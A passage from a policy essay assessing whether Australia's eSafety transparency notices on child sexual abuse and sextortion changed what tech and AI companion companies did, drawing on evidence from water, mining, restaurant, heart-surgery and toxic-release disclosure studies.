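Five of the six plans went ahead, and the exception was the only one about measurement. If Apple has since supplied its response time, the figure would be in the interactive dashboard where eSafety says the detailed answers now appear.

The five successes don't prove that the notices worked, because companies probably told eSafety about plans they already expected to carry out. But Discord's case hints that repetition may help. eSafety reported in October 2023 and again in August 2025 that the company was not blocking the links, and Discord started blocking them in the second half of 2025, possibly before the August report.

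Apple's reporting button is probably the best evidence that publication changed what a company did. In December 2022 eSafety reported that Apple gave users no way to report abuse from inside its services. Nearly two years later, Apple began letting children report unwanted nude images directly to the company, starting in Australia. In *Statement on Apple user reporting safety measure*, Inman Grant called this "no coincidence". The change is hard to explain by chance because it addressed the gap eSafety had identified and came first to eSafety's own country.

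However, Inman Grant has an interest in that explanation, and Apple had a legal reason to act as well as a reputational one, because enforceable industry standards for messaging services were about to take effect in Australia in December 2024. The button also left much of the problem unaddressed. According to eSafety, in late 2025 someone whose blackmailer had sent no image through iMessage still couldn't report the threat there.

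### Gaps that stayed open

Companies made the least progress in detecting live abuse in video calls. In the third report, covering the second half of 2025, only Microsoft used tools to detect it, on Teams. Apple's FaceTime, Google Meet, Facebook Messenger, Snapchat, Discord and WhatsApp had no such tools in any of the three reports.

In February 2025, Skype introduced a tool that switched off the video in a call if it found abuse. eSafety had been asking for one since 2022. The tool ran only in certain regions, including Australia, and only on calls involving high-risk users, and Skype closed three months after introducing it.

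Encryption explains part of the gap. FaceTime and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which stops the company from seeing what its users send, and Discord has used it for calls since September 2024. Teams isn't end-to-end encrypted by default, so the other companies may not be able to copy Microsoft's tool easily. Inman Grant nonetheless called the lack of progress "a failure of industry will, not of technical capability", and said the improvements so far were "more incremental than monumental".

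Companies mostly improved by extending existing tools, such as databases of known images and lists of links, or by speeding up work that moderators were already doing. They made less progress where they would have had to develop something new or weaken the privacy of calls. Publication may be enough to push a company into an easy improvement that it had been putting off, but not into a difficult one.

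Discord regressed, at least in eSafety's view. In 2024 it tested a tool that analysed the language of direct messages to teenagers for signs of sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to share intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. It dropped the tool after the first reporting period, saying the signals weren't accurate enough. eSafety called the decision concerning.

Discord may have been right to abandon the tool. During the trial it checked a statistically significant sample of the flagged messages, as a careful company should. If nine in ten alarms were false, the tool could do more harm than good by frightening thousands of teenagers. But Discord's error rate isn't public, so outsiders can't judge. Asking companies whether they use a tool will always make a decision like this look like a step back, whereas asking about the tool's precision could show whether Discord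 abandoned a useful safeguard or a bad one.

Discord kept other safeguards, including an alert when a stranger messages a teenager and a model that finds groups engaged in extortion. eSafety replied that blackmailers don't always belong to groups and that some are former partners.

The third report also contains a figure that could test whether measurement matters. Snap warns 13- to 17-year-olds when a possibly risky user messages them. Of the Australian teenagers who received a warning, 99.64% clicked through to the message and only 0.30% used the option to report or block the sender. Some of those messages were surely harmless, but a safeguard that almost everyone clicks past probably needs redesigning. Snap might not have noticed how few teenagers acted on the warning if it hadn't had to measure this.

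The fourth and last periodic report should show whether Snap does anything about it. The companies' answers were due in August 2026, and eSafety had not yet published its summary when The Next Web's *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse* covered the third report in July.

### Why the Australian record can't prove cause

Measuring what the notices achieved requires an estimate of what the same companies would have done without them, which usually comes from a comparison group of similar companies that received no notice. eSafety has no such group. Telegram, for example, came up in 558 of the sexual extortion complaints that eSafety received in the second half of 2025, compared with 695 for Instagram and 612 for WhatsApp. But Telegram wasn't part of the periodic round, so it didn't have to report a response time for that period.

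eSafety also chose the eight companies partly because their earlier answers had exposed safety problems. Any group picked for looking bad will tend to look better next time. Suppose a company's moderators had a large backlog in the months that eSafety happened to ask about. The backlog would probably shrink whether or not anyone published it, and the next figure would look like a response to the notice.

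The baseline is also uncertain. eSafety's questions and reporting periods differed between rounds and between companies, and eSafety says its comparisons with 2022 and 2023 are only a guide. In August 2025 it reported that Microsoft used no tools to detect live abuse on Xbox's group chats or on Teams. The corrected version of eSafety's *Snapshot of the first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025), issued that November, mentions only Teams. A reader who compared the uncorrected version with a later report could credit Microsoft with an improvement on Xbox that it never made. The original report gives the start of the first period as 15 June 2024, but eSafety's later pages give 15 July. An extra month would inflate counts but make little difference to medians.

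New laws took effect over the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from compelled reporting. The Australian standards for messaging and file-sharing services took effect in the month the first reporting period ended, so the improvements at Snap and Microsoft in early 2025 also followed a binding rule. Britain's duties on illegal content began in March 2025 and could have affected Snap's figures, which are worldwide. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s started on 10 December 2025, near the end of the third reporting period. The changes at AI companion companies are hard to attribute for the same reason.

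Finally, eSafety didn't test every answer, and X Corp's correction in 2023 showed that a company can get one badly wrong. The evidence could also make the notices look less effective than they were. eSafety hopes companies will learn from each other's answers, and if a company without a notice improved its service after reading about Snap, even a proper comparison group would understate the notices' effect.

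A faster response is only a step towards safety. eSafety reports that complaints to it about sexual extortion continue to rise, but that may reflect more abuse or more awareness. The best outcome figure comes from a 2025 survey by eSafety and the Australian Institute of Criminology, which found that 11.3% of 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 had been victims of sexual extortion. Repeating the survey every two years would produce a trend that no company could influence by changing its definitions.

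### Drinking water and mines

Researchers have measured the effect of disclosure more reliably where an official record of failures already covered all firms, including those the new rule didn't affect.

Since the late 1990s, federal law has required American water utilities to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations of safety standards. Utilities serving more than 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could often publish it in a newspaper or make copies available. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to study 517 Massachusetts utilities from 1990 to 2003. They found that the mailing requirement cut larger utilities' total violations by 30 to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

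These are big effects, and the comparison with smaller utilities rules out many other explanations, such as a general improvement in treatment technology. It doesn't rule out differences in money and staff between large and small utilities, and the study covers only one state.

Some of the fall may not have been real. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling Out*, found that some Massachusetts water systems took extra samples to avoid violating a bacteria rule. For larger systems, the rule allowed up to 5% of a month's samples to test positive. A utility with 3 positives in 40 samples was at 7.5% and in violation, but 20 more clean samples would bring it to exactly 5% and into compliance without making the water any cleaner.

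Mining provides a neater test because the US mine safety regulator had already long published each mine's safety record online. A 2010 law required companies that file reports with the US financial regulator to include their mines' safety records in those reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with other mines. Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

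The loss of productivity makes the safety gains more believable, because it suggests that the companies spent time and effort on them. The figures were already public, and the law only moved them to a place where investors and senior managers would see them. However, an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine in April 2010, shortly before the law passed. Listed owners may have been under unusual pressure afterwards, which could explain some of the gains.

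### Restaurants and hospitals

Restaurant hygiene grades were for years the favourite example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a window card with a grade based on their latest inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to pay attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

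Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) rechecked the last result with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, and it disappeared. Before grading began, southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, so hospital admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high and fell when the outbreak ended. The researchers found the same fall in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

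Jin and Leslie had a comparison group and a real health outcome, which is far more than eSafety has, but an unusual starting point still misled them. The Australian figures could mislead in the same way, because the 2022 response times might also be unusual.

Disclosure can make people worse off. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital or surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere and found that doctors and hospitals had begun avoiding severely ill patients, and that outcomes for sicker patients had worsened. A chatbot company that had to publish its failures in conversations about suicide might similarly end every such conversation at the first sign of distress. That would improve its figures but leave some lonely people with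 nothing to talk to.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In the water, mining and restaurant cases, somebody had already measured the problem and the law changed who saw the result, so those cases don't show whether forcing companies to measure something for the first time has any effect. The closest example of such a requirement is the Toxics Release Inventory, which the US Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. It requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release.

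The first figures shocked people, apparently including some managers. The chemical company Monsanto promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) estimated that companies in the inventory lost an average of US$4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government published the data in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

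Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1995. But, as in Australia, measurement started with the policy, so nobody had comparable figures from before the inventory. Stricter air pollution laws also came in in 1990. For both reasons, it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to disclosure.

Some of the reported cuts in toxic releases were not real. *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) found that some of the largest came from changes in how factories classified or estimated their waste. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors, which didn't always show a matching fall.

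The reporting threshold could also make releases appear to fall more than they did. A factory that uses a chemical without making or processing it has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds in a year. If it uses 10,100 pounds one year and releases 2,000, then uses 9,900 the next year and releases 1,960, its actual releases fall by 2% but its reported releases fall to zero. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts might come from this effect. A law that required only chatbots with more than a million users to report misuse would have the same flaw, since a service that slipped to 990,000 users would seem to have eliminated misuse.

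| Disclosure | Who could be compared | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water reports | Large and small utilities in one state | 30 to 44% fewer violations | Extra sampling to stay within limits |
| Mine safety in financial reports | Mines of reporting companies and other mines | 13% fewer injuries | A disaster at a listed company's mine |
| Restaurant grades | Los Angeles and other Californian counties | First estimate of 20% fewer hospital admissions | Later research found no such effect |
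| Heart surgery death rates | Two states and the rest of the country | Worse outcomes for sicker patients | Covers only the early years |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Nobody, before the first reports | Reported releases fell by almost half | Some cuts existed only on paper |

### When disclosure works

Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies*, reviewed eight American disclosure systems, from financial reports to nutrition labels. They concluded that disclosure works only when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who read it and the companies that supply it. Readers therefore have to see the figure when it can affect a decision, be able to act on it, and act in a way the company cares about.

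How the figure reaches people matters a great deal. The Massachusetts utilities that improved had to mail the report to customers. The mines' records were publicly available online, but they had more effect once they appeared in a document that investors already read.

Disclosure can change what a company does even when readers can't switch to a competitor. Almost nobody can choose a different water company, yet the utilities improved, perhaps because customers could complain to local officials or because managers didn't want to mail out bad news. The mines improved too, though investors never visited them. But the company must expect some consequence, even if only embarrassment.

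The figure also has to be hard to improve without improving safety, which is the problem of metric gaming.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

Few ordinary users are likely to see eSafety's findings. The detailed periodic answers are in a dashboard that works best on a screen at least 800 pixels wide, which is wider than most phones held upright. Journalists, politicians and campaigners do read the summaries, and the companies' rivals can too. But a parent whose child wants to download a companion app would have to know that eSafety exists to look for them. A fairer test of disclosure would put two or three figures where people choose the app, such as its app store page or sign-up screen. For example, the page could state that half of reports to the company were still open after a week.

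People can act on a published figure more easily with chatbots than with water, since most can switch chatbots in a minute. Switching is harder for some users of companion apps, who are emotionally attached to them. Business customers already ask suppliers about security and could ask for misuse figures too. Diners prefer clean kitchens, but some people choose a companion app because it has few filters, and a low figure for checks on prompts would attract them. A regulator can't rely on customers to punish such a company.

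Customers can do little about AI that a developer uses only internally, because the public doesn't buy it. Most people also would not know what a good monitoring figure looks like. The readers who matter are governments, investors and the developer's own staff, so a report to a regulator with the power to act is likely to do more to change the developer's behavior than a page on a website.

Whether a company cares depends on what it has to lose. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple have shareholders, advertisers or business customers, and governments that could regulate them further. They usually respond to criticism, though sometimes by disputing the measure. A Google spokesperson, for example, told AAP that eSafety's criticism of YouTube was about metrics and not safety. A small companion company whose subscribers like its lack of rules has much less reputation to protect. Chub AI stopped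 serving Australia, while Character.AI, the largest of the four companion companies and the one facing lawsuits, changed the most.

The evidence therefore best supports disclosure by large developers of general chatbots, in places where customers and investors will see the figures. For small companion services, and for safeguards that are expensive to build, publication alone seems unlikely to be enough, and regulators will need enforceable rules such as Australia's codes.

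### Testing the effect on purpose

A regulator could learn much more by planning the comparison before it sends the orders. eSafety might choose 16 chatbot companies, require all of them to report response times from the same date, and draw lots to decide which eight to name publicly in the first year and which eight to name a year later. If the companies named first sped up more than the others during that first year, publication would be the likely reason. If all 16 sped up by the same amount, having to measure might have been enough, though a new law or better software could also explain it.

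Sixteen companies are too few to detect a small effect. Withholding eight companies' results for a year would also be hard to defend if one of them turned out to be dangerous, though eSafety could keep its right to publish early in an emergency. The draft Digital Duty of Care law would make a larger trial possible, because eSafety could order a whole class of services to publish figures, and such an order could in principle set different start dates for different services.
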